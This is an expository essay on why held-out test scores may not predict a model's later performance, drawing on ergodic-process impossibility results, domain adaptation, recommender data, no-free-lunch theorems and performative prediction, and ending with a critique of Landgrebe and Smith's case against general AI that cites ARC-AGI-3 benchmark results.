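Developers might hope to assume only that the process is stationary and ergodic, which is weaker than all these conditions. By the ergodic theorem, the long-run frequency of any event of finite length, such as three wrong predictions in a row, then equals its true probability. An endless record would therefore be enough to determine the model's long-run accuracy.

The theorem puts no bound on how long this takes, and no fixed number of days is enough to estimate long-run accuracy to within 10 points for every stationary ergodic process. For any number of days n, a counterexample is the two-regime process with its starting regime chosen by coin toss and its daily switching probability lowered to 1/(100n). This process is still stationary and ergodic, and the model's long-run accuracy is still 79 percent. But with a probability of 99 percent the process does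 not switch during the n days, so the record shows an accuracy near 98 percent or near 60 percent.

If the switching probability were exactly zero, the process would not be ergodic, for the same reason as in the bathroom scales example. No finite record can show whether the probability is zero or just very small, so none can establish that the process is ergodic. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use this point to argue that nobody can sample complex processes representatively.

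Ryabko concludes that no method can have a finite-time bound on its probability of error if stationarity and ergodicity are the only assumptions. Ryabko does not see this as a practical hindrance in itself, because a result about the limit holds once the samples are large enough. But a developer with 500 days of data cannot know whether "large enough" means five years or five thousand.

### Two records from the same process

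Developers also want to know whether their test data and the data that arrive after release come from the same process. Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, considers two independent records of zeros and ones, which could mark a model's right and wrong predictions. A procedure takes both records up to day n and outputs "same process" or "different processes". It succeeds if the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as n grows, however slowly. Ryabko proved that no procedure succeeds for every pair of stationary ergodic processes.

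Slow switching again causes the problem. Suppose two independent 500-day records come from the same two-regime process, and each is equally likely to start in regime A or B. The probability that one record stays in A throughout and the other in B is about 18 percent. The model is then right on about 98 percent of days in one record and 60 percent in the other, and any sensible procedure would classify the two as different. Longer records solve the problem for this process, but it returns for a process that switches more slowly.

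The proof builds a single process that combines slow changes on ever longer timescales. It starts by supposing that some procedure always succeeds.

1. Give the procedure two records that contain only ones. They come from the same process, so by some day t₀ it must answer "same" with high probability.
2. Take two processes that also start with ones until day t₀, after which one of them sometimes produces zeros and the other never does. They differ, so by some later day t₁ the procedure must answer "different" with high probability.
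3. Merge the two into one process with a hidden switch. A fair coin sets the switch to one behaviour or the other, and the process keeps that setting until a reset that cannot come before t₁. Half the time, two independent runs have opposite settings, and up to t₁ they look just like runs of two different processes. The procedure therefore answers "different" with a probability near one half, although the right answer is "same".
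4. On longer records the procedure must return to "same" by some day t₂. Add another switch with a later reset, and it goes wrong again.

Repeating these steps forever produces a single stationary ergodic process on which the procedure's answers never settle, which contradicts the supposition. This limiting process also belongs to the narrower class of B-processes, which consists of finite-memory Markov chains with no fixed cycle and the processes that such chains can closely approximate.

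Ryabko adds that the same proof rules out a general procedure for an easier question, whether ones have the same long-run frequency in both processes. For a deployed model, this means that no procedure can decide in general whether the test record and the record of use come from processes with the same long-run error rate. There is also no procedure that can decide, for all stationary ergodic processes, whether a single record contains a change from one process to another.

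The theorem is a worst-case result that uses a process built to defeat one particular procedure, and nothing suggests that wind farms or parcel deliveries behave like this process. Successful procedures do exist for narrower classes of process, including independent draws. The theorem rules out a procedure that works without any assumption about how slowly the process may change.

### Tests that are usually right but never settle

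Some questions about stationary ergodic processes have a test that works in the limit. *Weak but Not Strong Asymptotic Testability* (Yao, July 2026) shows that such a test may still fail for someone who watches a single record.

A test is weakly consistent if its probability of a wrong answer falls to zero as the record grows. It is strongly consistent if, on almost every record, its answer eventually becomes right and stays right. A test can be weakly consistent without being strongly consistent. For example, a test that errs on day n with probability 1/n, independently of other days, is weakly consistent because 1/n falls to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the test almost surely errs infinitely often.

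That test is merely a poor one, and a better test of the same question might be strongly consistent. Ryabko conjectured in 2019 that every question with a weakly consistent test also has a strongly consistent one. Yao disproved this by constructing two families of stationary ergodic processes that a weakly consistent test can tell apart but no strongly consistent test can.

In Yao's processes, the output consists of short code words. Each gives the state, on or off, of one hidden component from an infinite numbered list, and high-numbered components appear rarely. In the "off" family, the share of time that a component is on approaches zero as its number rises, and in the "on" family it approaches one. The weakly consistent test uses a single code word, for a component whose number rises slowly with the length of the record.

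For any test claimed to be strongly consistent, Yao uses slowly switching two-state chains to build a process in the "off" family on which the test fails. Chain s controls a block of components and is on for only 1/(s + 1) of the time, but in very long spells. The probability that it is on throughout the early stretch of the record chosen for that chain is therefore close to 1/(s + 1). These probabilities have an infinite sum and the chains are independent, so almost every record contains infinitely many stretches throughout which the corresponding chain is on. At the end of nearly all of these stretches, the record looks as if it came from the "on" family, and the test gives the wrong answer.

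The result applies to families without regularity conditions, and Yao leaves open whether the conjecture holds for more regular ones. Still, a company that runs one model in one market sees only one record. Under a weak guarantee, its verdict on any given late day is probably right, but there may be no day after which the verdict stays right.

### What developers can still estimate and test

In 1990 Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss wrote that, outside the class of B-processes, "one cannot hope to guess the long-term behaviour from finite information". Ryabko objects that this depends on how one measures the distance between a guess and the truth. Ornstein and Weiss used a strict distance, in which two processes are close only if they can be paired so that their outputs seldom differ. They proved that no method can estimate this distance consistently for all stationary ergodic processes.

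Ryabko uses a weaker distance, called the distributional distance. For two processes with finitely many symbols, it adds up the absolute differences between the two processes' probabilities for every word of length k, multiplies the sum by 1/(k(k + 1)), and then adds the results for all k. Words of more than 99 symbols have only 1 percent of the total weight, so the distance largely ignores patterns that extend over long periods. Analysts estimate it by replacing each probability with the word's frequency in the record. By the ergodic theorem, the estimate converges to the true distance for every pair of stationary ergodic processes, but no speed of convergence is guaranteed.

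This is enough to answer some comparative questions. Suppose developers have one record from each of two different processes, and a third record that they know comes from one of those two. They can assign the third record to whichever process is nearer, and as the records grow, this rule almost surely makes only finitely many mistakes. One distance converges to zero and the other to a positive value, so the smaller one eventually identifies the source. With only two records, deciding whether both come from the same process would require knowing whether a small distance is converging to zero, and developers would need a rate of convergence to tell. For a similar reason, developers who know that a record contains one change can estimate where it is, but they cannot in general decide whether a record contains a change.

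Tests also remain possible when the alternative is specific enough. No test can distinguish independent draws from every alternative, because one alternative is a process that is certain to produce exactly the observed data. But Ryabko shows that there is a consistent test for independent draws against all other stationary ergodic processes, and likewise for Markov chains. In the two-regime example, such a test would eventually detect that the model's errors are not independent, but only after the first switch.

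Developers can test a narrower alternative in finite time if they first decide how rare a change still matters to them. The arithmetic is the same as for a test without failures. If the process starts in A and 3,000 days pass without a switch, they can reject, at the 5 percent level, any daily switching probability of 1/1000 or more. But if the probability is 1/10,000, or about one change in 27 years, there is a 74 percent chance of seeing no switch in 3,000 days, so a clean record of that length is hardly any evidence against it. Monitoring a deployed model for change is subject to the same limit.

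## What cannot be recovered when the sample differs from the target

Developers sometimes know that the target will differ from the sample, and may have some of the new inputs. The courier, for example, has the list of January's parcels before any of them arrives. Research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one distribution and applied to another, shows how much developers can learn from such a list about the error in January.

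### A bound with one unknown term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for models that give yes-or-no answers. For a model f with risk R_S(f) on the source and R_T(f) on the target,

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + D + λ.

D is a distance between the source and target distributions of inputs. Two models may disagree more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other, and D is the largest such difference for any pair of models in the class that the developers are considering. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source risk and target risk that any single model in the class achieves.

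The proof compares f with this best joint model. On the target, f can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint model or where the joint model is wrong. The rate of disagreement on the target is at most D higher than on the source. On the source, the two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

The courier can estimate the source risk from its held-out set and D from the two lists of parcels, without knowing any January outcome. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does little better than chance, the two sets of inputs are close by the standard of that kind of classifier. But the estimate needs an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the richness of the class, usually measured by its VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000, which is low for a neural network,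 and a million inputs from each distribution, the theorem's allowance is 68 percentage points. An estimate of D can therefore serve as a warning, but it seldom gives a useful guarantee.

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to estimate λ, because λ depends on the target outcomes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "nonestimable term". Suppose again that the courier's records omit the weather and that D is zero. Suppose also that 27 percent of parcels would be on time in October but late in January, with the same description in both months. Any model is wrong about each of these parcels in one of the two months, so λ is at least 27 percent. A model with a 3 percent error in October could then have a 30 percent error in January.

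The unknown term is often small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user. The new user's mail may look quite different, but people generally agree on what is spam, so one filter can do well for everyone. The developers know about this agreement from their experience with email users, not from the data.

### Two error rates for the same data

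*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can determine a model's target accuracy from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs without making assumptions about how the source and target differ. The same data can be consistent with one error rate if only the inputs have shifted and with a different error rate if only the outcome rates have shifted.

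The two rates can be far apart. A hypothetical clinic has records of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had a certain disease. Half of those 200 had a fever, and none of the healthy patients did. The clinic's model predicts the disease whenever a patient has a fever, so it misses the other 100 patients with the disease and has an error rate of 10 percent. The next year, the share of patients with a fever rises from 10 percent to 40 percent.

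The clinic may have started inviting people with a fever to come in, leaving the chance of disease among patients with and without a fever unchanged. One in nine of the patients without a fever is then ill, so the model's error is 60 percent × 1/9, or 6.7 percent. Alternatively, the disease may have spread while still causing a fever in half of those who have it. Then 80 percent of patients are ill and the model misses half of them, so its error is 40 percent. The old records and the new temperature readings are identical in the two cases, so the clinic can't use them to tell which error rate applies. It could find out by testing a few dozen patients without a fever, since one in nine of them is ill in the first case and two in three in the second.

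A common remedy is to reweight the old cases so that their inputs match the new ones. This works for the clinic if only the inputs have shifted, but it gives the same 6.7 percent if something else has changed. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the problem is general. They describe pairs of tasks that look the same in all the available data, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other. Reweighting usually assumes that the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same, but they show that this isn't enough to guarantee successful learning. The two sets of inputs must also be similar, and some model in the learner's class must do well on both.

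Several methods estimate target accuracy from unlabelled data, and they have worked in a variety of experiments. According to *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), anyone who uses them implicitly assumes that whatever made them work will also hold for future shifts. The paper instead proposes a bound with an explicit assumption. The reasoning is that if every reasonably simple rule consistent with the data implies a low target error, a low error is more likely than a high one, which would require the true rule to be very complex.

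These impossibility results concern worst cases. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) observe that many models perform well on targets quite unlike their training data, although bounds based on distance rarely guarantee it. Instead of relying on distance, they assume that some underlying relation stays the same in both distributions, and work out when source data alone are enough for accurate classification, when unlabelled target data are also needed, and when labelled target data are necessary. Their guarantees are for large samples, and developers still have to justify the assumed relation from outside the data.

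### Possible worlds in a table of ratings

A film recommender's data form a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Nickel defines the task as predicting every viewer's opinion of every film, so the target gives equal weight to every cell. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the filled ones were collected passively and over-represent popular films.

Nickel calls a complete table a possible world if it agrees with every observed rating and with the developers' general assumptions about such tables. The data cannot determine which possible world is real. A setting is test-valid if there is at least one model whose estimated risk is within a chosen margin of its true risk in nearly all possible worlds, as weighted by some probability distribution. This standard is lenient because a single model can meet it.

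The general assumption is that the table has rank at most k. In a table of rank 2, two numbers describe each film, such as its amounts of comedy and action, and two weights describe each viewer's taste. The rating is the comedy times the comedy weight plus the action times the action weight. Suppose a viewer has rated only one film, which has one unit each of comedy and action, and gave it four stars. The weights could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, which would predict four stars, two stars and one star for a film with one unit of comedy and no action. Rating a second film with a different mix would determine both weights. In general, recovering a table of rank k requires at least k ratings for each viewer and k for each film.

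Some part of the data may meet this requirement even if the whole does not. One finds it by removing every viewer and film with fewer than k ratings, and repeating this until all that remain have at least k ratings among themselves. This remainder is called the k-core. Nickel's central lemma is that the setting is not test-valid if the k-core is smaller than the full data and all possible worlds of rank k or less have equal weight. This holds for every model and every way of estimating risk from the data, including methods designed to correct for biased sampling.

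The theorem adds a typical feature of social data, in which a few people contribute a great deal and most contribute little. The share of viewers with more than k ratings then falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α), for some positive number α. Among n viewers, the expected number for whom a test can be valid is at most

n × u(k) × k^(−α),

where u(k) is a factor that changes only slowly with k.

Nickel illustrates the theorem with figures matched to Book-Crossing, a collection of readers' ratings of books. With α = 2.38 and a minimum of eight ratings per reader, the share of readers with enough ratings is (8/k)^2.38:

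| Rank of readers' tastes | Share of readers for whom a test can be valid |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 20 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

These percentages come from a fitted curve, not a count of readers. They are also upper limits, because a reader with k ratings may still fall outside the k-core if too few other people have rated the same books. Nobody knows the true rank of readers' tastes, so it is unclear which row applies.

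Nickel also argues that collecting more data in the same way is hopelessly inefficient. In an example with ten million items, α = 2.5 and at least five observations per item, Nickel calculates that drawing a randomly chosen item even once would take at least 2 × 10²¹ samples. That figure conflicts with the example's assumptions, which imply about 83 million observations in total. If items keep appearing at the same rates, an average item reappears after about 12 million draws. Bringing the rarest items from five observations to 100 would take roughly twenty times the existing data, which is a lot of data but far less than 10²¹ samples.

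### One hundred tables that fit MovieLens

Nickel tested the idea on MovieLens 100k, a standard set of 100,000 film ratings from one to five stars. The experiment produced 100 complete tables, each of rank 50 up to a small numerical error, that matched the observed ratings almost perfectly. The program built the tables one at a time, favoring differences from earlier tables while keeping every rating within the permitted range.

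The tables disagreed widely about the empty cells. For half of those cells, the largest gap between any two tables was more than 77 percent of the maximum possible, or about three stars. The median gap between two tables ranged from 23 to 49 percent of the maximum, depending on the pair, or about one to two stars. A model that matched one table exactly would therefore make large errors if another were the true one, and no test on the observed ratings could distinguish the two tables.

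The shortage of data affects some groups more than others. If tastes had rank 60 and were equally complex in every group, the necessary condition would hold for 67 percent of the viewers listed as technicians but only 14 percent of those listed as homemakers.

The program searched for disagreement, so the experiment shows what is consistent with the ratings, not what is probable. Many of the 100 tables may describe tastes that no real audience has, but ruling them out requires knowledge of film audiences beyond the ratings and the limit on rank.

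### How much depends on the uniform weights

Nickel's negative result requires both a uniform target and a uniform weight on possible worlds. The uniform target is stricter than many services need. If a service only needs to measure how well it predicts ratings for the films its viewers choose, and their habits stay the same, ratings held out at random are a fair sample of that target. Nickel accepts that tests are valid for the sampling distribution and can be valid within high k-cores. But a recommender also has to decide which unfamiliar films to suggest, and that decision requires information about ratings that viewers would not have supplied on their own.

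The assumption that all possible worlds are equally likely is harder to defend. The viewer who gave one film four stars could also have weights of 1,000 and −996, and would then give a pure comedy 1,000 stars. Such weights can be arbitrarily large, and no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space. Nickel therefore uses uniform distributions over regions that grow without limit. Nearly all the probability ends up on worlds with absurdly large ratings, which is why the probability of a close estimate in the lemma is exactly zero.

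This weighting leads to a strange result when the sample is unbiased. If a service drew 1,500 cells at random from a large table and asked the viewers for those ratings, most viewers would have fewer than k ratings, so the test would be invalid under the lemma as stated. Yet for the same sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.5 percent of the largest possible loss, whatever the table's rank, and Nickel endorses that guarantee elsewhere in the paper. The two results are compatible only because Hoeffding's inequality assumes bounded losses, while the lemma's possible worlds have no bound, even though real star ratings do.

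For a service with bounded ratings and a biased sample, the MovieLens experiment is better evidence than the lemma because its tables stayed within the rating scale. As a remedy, Nickel recommends collecting ratings that enlarge the k-core. Collecting ratings for randomly chosen cells would be enough to measure a model's average error over the whole table, but learning each viewer's taste would take far more ratings.

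### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems

David Hume described the general difficulty in 1739. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs it, is that any inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because inferring that a past pattern will continue already relies on it.

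*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Loosely stated, for any two learning algorithms, the first has lower expected error outside the training set on as many possible problems as the second does. This holds even if one algorithm picks the model with the best cross-validation score and the other picks the model with the worst.

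Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts each morning from the mornings before it makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every such rule has an expected error of 50 percent, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

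Critics reply that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all conceivable ones. Giving every history the same probability assumes that the past carries no information about the future, which is a strong belief about the world and not a neutral starting point. For example, someone who gave equal weight to every possible labelling of 10,000 unseen cases would be about 95 percent sure that any given model's error rate on them was between 49 and 51 percent.

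Wolpert answered that the user of an algorithm must show that the true distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution just as much, and they see little reason to think that learning problems come from a distribution at all. They accept the weaker claim that every rule for getting from data to conclusions fails on some problem that another rule could learn. In their view, methods such as cross-validation are justified relative to a class of models, and the user has to defend the choice of that class for the problem at hand.

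A good held-out score is evidence that the labels are not random. If a coin toss decided whether each parcel was late, the courier's model would almost never get 97 percent of 1,500 new cases right. But the score is not evidence about winter. Nickel considers the theorem on passive data stronger than the no-free-lunch theorems because it allows for regular, low-rank worlds. The critics' reply still applies in part, since Nickel also gives all of those worlds the same weight.

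### Predicting an agent after an intervention

Similar limits apply to predicting what a decision-making system will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how far an AI system's behaviour in one setting determines its choices in another. They assumed, in the observer's favour, that the system always picks the option that scores best in its internal model of the world, and that this model is exactly right about each option's effects in the original setting. The observer also knows those effects but cannot see the model.

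In one example, a system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients naturally have a certain blood pressure reading. Of these patients, all do well on B and half do well on A. The hospital is considering using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them this reading. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

The drug changes nothing for the 40 percent who would have had the reading anyway, and their results contribute 20 percentage points to B's overall advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would do with that reading. The system's internal model could predict that all of them would do well only on B, or that all of them would do well only on A, so the overall advantage it predicts for B could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. Without any observations the range would have been −100 to +100, so the record narrows the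 range but does not establish which choice is better.

The range depends on how common the new condition was in the old setting. If 90 percent of patients had naturally had the reading, with the same results on each treatment, the advantage for B would be between 35 and 55 points, and the observer could be certain the system would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system in several experimental settings also narrows the range. But if the observer knows that something about a variable will change but not how, the range returns to −100 to +100 points, whatever the record contains.

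Relaxing the assumptions usually widens the range. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the internal model to be slightly wrong about the original setting, the range in the example widened to between −55 and +88 points. Knowing which variables influence which others can narrow it again. Adding held-out cases from the original setting cannot narrow it, because the calculation already treats the probabilities there as known exactly.

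### Models that change their own target

People act on predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes that a model was built to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, formalises this by giving each model f its own target distribution, P(f), which describes the cases that arise once f is in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later research, defines the performative risk of f as its average loss over P(f). A held-out set collected before release comes from a different distribution, P(g), where g is whatever model or custom guided decisions at the time.

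*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that in one group of borrowers the default rate is 4 percent plus half the rate that the lender predicts. The lender has always predicted 4 percent, so 6 percent of past borrowers defaulted. A new model trained on their records predicts 6 percent, which matches the default rate in the held-out records. Once the lender uses this model to set interest rates, 7 percent default.

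The lender can retrain on the new records, but the next model predicts 7 percent and 7.5 percent of borrowers default. Later rounds approach 8 percent. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the lender is using a suboptimal model for current conditions throughout such a cycle. At 8 percent the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues describe this kind of equilibrium, in which the model is optimal for the distribution it produces. The equilibrium need not be good for anyone, since lower predictions would have led to fewer defaults. If each extra percentage point of predicted risk added more than one point to the default rate, each retraining would instead move the rate further from equilibrium.

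A prediction about people doesn't have this effect if nobody acts on it, and sometimes the effect is too small to matter. Where the effect is large, the lender can measure it by using the new model for a few hundred randomly chosen applicants, because each borrower mainly responds to their own interest rate. A small trial would be less informative for a traffic forecast, because telling one driver in a hundred that a road is clear won't fill it, but telling every driver might.

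## The argument that complex processes can never be sampled representatively

Despite the limits described so far, a held-out score can support a conclusion about later use if developers have the right data or an assumption they can justify. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, argue that for some processes the right data cannot exist. In their view, nobody can collect representative samples of human conversation or moral conduct, and machines with general human-level intelligence are impossible. They published a second edition of the book in 2025. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument in terms of training and test distributions.

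### The steps of the argument

The argument concerns complex systems, and *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists the seven properties the book gives for them. A complex system gains and loses elements over time, and its elements interact in ways that depend on their function. Several physical forces act in it at once, a supply of energy keeps it away from equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so small initial differences can grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic. Brains, languages and economies are standard examples.

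Applied to held-out scores, the argument has six steps:

1. Human intelligence and the environment in which it operates are complex systems, and complex systems are non-ergodic.
2. A held-out score carries over to use only if the training, test and deployment data come from one fixed distribution.
3. If the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution.
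4. A low held-out error therefore guarantees nothing about future performance.
5. The difference is permanent, so nobody can ever sample such a process adequately.
6. No machine can therefore master an open environment, and general human-level AI is impossible.

*Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024) accepts the impossibility claim and repeats one of the book's illustrations, the length of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and on whether that person has just looked at a phone. Every reply creates a situation that may never have occurred before. The book concludes, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), that the examples come from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

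Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 and agrees with the theorems on changing distributions. Step 2 is a little too strong because Kuznetsov and Mohri's bound, for instance, allows the distribution to change, although developers then have to assume that part of the change is small. The serious gaps are at step 3, which does not follow from non-ergodicity, and step 6, which does not follow from the absence of a guarantee.

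### Non-ergodic processes need not change

Landgrebe and Smith define ergodicity in the standard way, for systems whose overall probabilities stay the same over time. Such a system is ergodic if it does not divide into separate regions that its trajectories never leave. Step 3 requires next year to differ from this year, but nothing in this definition makes a non-ergodic system change from one year to the next.

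The bathroom scales described earlier are stationary but not ergodic. A buyer could work out a correction for their own scale by weighing an object of known weight on sixty mornings, then test the correction on thirty held-out mornings. They could rely on the result for as long as the scale keeps behaving the same way, though the correction would fail on somebody else's scale.

The same holds for stationary processes in general. Any one record stays within a single region and its averages settle to that region's values, so the process looks ergodic along that record. Developers who use a model only on the process that produced their record do not need data from the other regions, because the process will never enter them. Non-ergodicity becomes a problem when they apply the model to another process, such as a second hospital whose habits have always been different.

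In the two-regime example, the developers are better off if the process is non-ergodic. If the probability of switching is exactly zero, the process is non-ergodic, and a model trained in regime A stays right on 98 percent of days forever. If the probability is 1/1000 a day, the process is ergodic, and the model's accuracy falls to 79 percent in the long run. The same 500-day record from A, which gives an accurate forecast when switching is impossible, would then greatly overstate long-run accuracy.

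Landgrebe and Smith worry mostly about change, which is a failure of stationarity. Their example is a bottle of water, which is ergodic in equilibrium and becomes non-ergodic when someone heats it. As the water warms, its molecules move faster, so the distribution of their speeds changes. A conversation that keeps producing new situations is similar.

The argument improves if "non-stationary" replaces "non-ergodic" in steps 1 and 3. Step 3 is then nearly true by definition. But a process can change in some respects and stay the same in others, and only changes that affect a model's errors affect its score. English has gained thousands of words since 2000, while its word order has hardly changed. Landgrebe and Smith grant that large language models are workable partial models of syntax, which is a product of human minds and societies.

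They also express the difference between the two distributions in set notation, as deployment containing something that training lacks. But whether deployment contains new kinds of cases is a poor test of whether a score will hold. In the hypothetical fever clinic, error could have risen from 10 to 40 percent without any new kind of patient. A model may also handle a new kind of case well, as a spam filter does with a message nobody has sent before.

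### A non-ergodic gamble that a learner can predict

One of the paper's own examples shows that step 3 fails. It comes from the physicist Ole Peters. A player bets their whole wealth in every round, and a fair coin decides whether the wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. A single player who continues for a long time gets about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each multiplies the wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The player's growth factor per round is therefore

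√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 130 times the starting stake, but the median player has half a percent of the stake left, and only about one player in seven is ahead. A few enormous winners account for the high average.

Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, since following one player for longer never reveals the average over all players. A held-out test still works, because the factors are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the quantity it measures stays the same. Suppose a learner has a record of 20,000 rounds, holds out half of them, and estimates from the other half that a player loses about 5 percent a round. If half of the held-out rounds are wins, Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points on the share of wins puts the loss between 3.9 and 6.3 percent a round, with 95 percent confidence. This result applies to every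 later round and to every other player of the same game.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this kind of reply and answer that the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Nor, they say, does it justify treating non-ergodic phenomena as regular, meaning that they contain recurrent patterns. The same two factors recur forever in the gamble, whereas new elements and interactions keep appearing in a living language or an economy.

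This is a reasonable point about the gamble, but it replaces the original argument with another, in which the obstacle to learning is a lack of recurrent patterns rather than non-ergodicity. Tasks differ in whether they have recurrent patterns and how long those patterns last. Snow slows vans in much the same way every January, although the courier's customers, drivers and roads all belong to complex systems. The company could not use a general theorem about complexity to determine whether last winter's delays are a guide to next winter's.

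### From "no guarantee" to "cannot"

Even if steps 1 to 5 are all correct, step 6 does not follow, because a model can succeed without a guarantee that it will. The courier's model had no guarantee for winter but might still have done well then, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule that out.

People are a difficulty for the argument, because childhood is not a representative sample of the fifty years that follow it, yet most adults cope. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people can handle situations they have not sampled, and even define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation. A system can therefore cope with an open environment without having sampled it representatively. If machines cannot, the reason must be something other than the lack of a representative sample.

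Landgrebe and Smith argue in the book that engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. They say this would require a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour, and that no such model of a complex system is possible.

Simon objects that this sets the standard for coping too high. People dealing with a hurricane rely on rough and often faulty approximations rather than exact predictions of its whole course, and computer models, though imperfect, may be the best tools available. If approximate models are enough for coping, a machine could have them too. If they are not, people do not cope either, and the comparison gives no reason to think machines inferior.

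A second objection from Simon rests on a distinction between two kinds of emulation. Token-level emulation copies one particular thing, such as a hurricane now at sea, closely enough to predict where it will come ashore. Type-level emulation produces a new example of the same kind, such as a simulated storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Chaos may rule out token-level emulation but still allow type-level emulation. Copying a particular person's mind might need token-level emulation, but a machine with human-level intelligence would need only the type-level kind.

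Landgrebe and Smith write in the 2026 paper that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is true, and it supports Simon, because the simulated brain would respond to a new situation as the original would and so would cope equally well without such a model. Simon's distinction helps less with the long-run use of an ordinary prediction model. A forecaster of storm damage needs only the typical behaviour of storms, but that behaviour can change over several decades.

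*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) questions the book's use of the word "impossible", which is mainly in the mathematical sense. The halting problem is an example of this sense, because a proof shows that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (nobody currently knows how to model complex systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (no method could ever exist), and concludes that the evidence supports only the first. The book argues that a solution would take a discovery greater than the invention of calculus, and cites the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no such discovery will come. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have foreseen calculus.

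The later paper nearly concedes the point by describing the necessary models as unobtainable in practice and accepting that this is compatible with a brain being computable in principle. Landgrebe and Smith still maintain that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. Their claim about which models engineers can obtain in practice can be checked against the models engineers do obtain.

Driving gives some evidence of this kind. According to Rapaport, the book's standard for self-driving cars is reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. He answers that the sensible comparison is with the number of serious accidents human drivers have. Nobody has proved that Waymo's cars are this reliable, yet on open streets they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

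### The prediction about new tasks

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail if evaluators test them on non-ergodic data that are held out of training, continuously renewed and protected against optimisation. Their reason is that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training material (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because nearly every long question that a user types is a new sequence, and models answer many of them correctly. A more interesting version concerns new kinds of task.

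ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes fairly close to the test they describe. According to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, it has 135 game-like environments, some public and the rest wholly or partly private. Players receive no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1 percent, as the news site The Decoder reported, and some weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43 percent.

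The scores at that point fit the prediction, but they were also compatible with machines being a few months away from success. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 on July 9 and 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on July 24. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent at its highest reasoning effort on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores between 17.5 and 59.3 percent for lower reasoning settings.

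Scores are higher still when the software around the model keeps its earlier reasoning between steps. ARC Prize reports 99.9 percent for the same model with this setup. In another run with that setup, at its highest reasoning effort, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. It worked out each game's mechanics and recorded them in its own compact notation, which it used to plan its moves. For November, ARC Prize lists 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2, without stating the setup.

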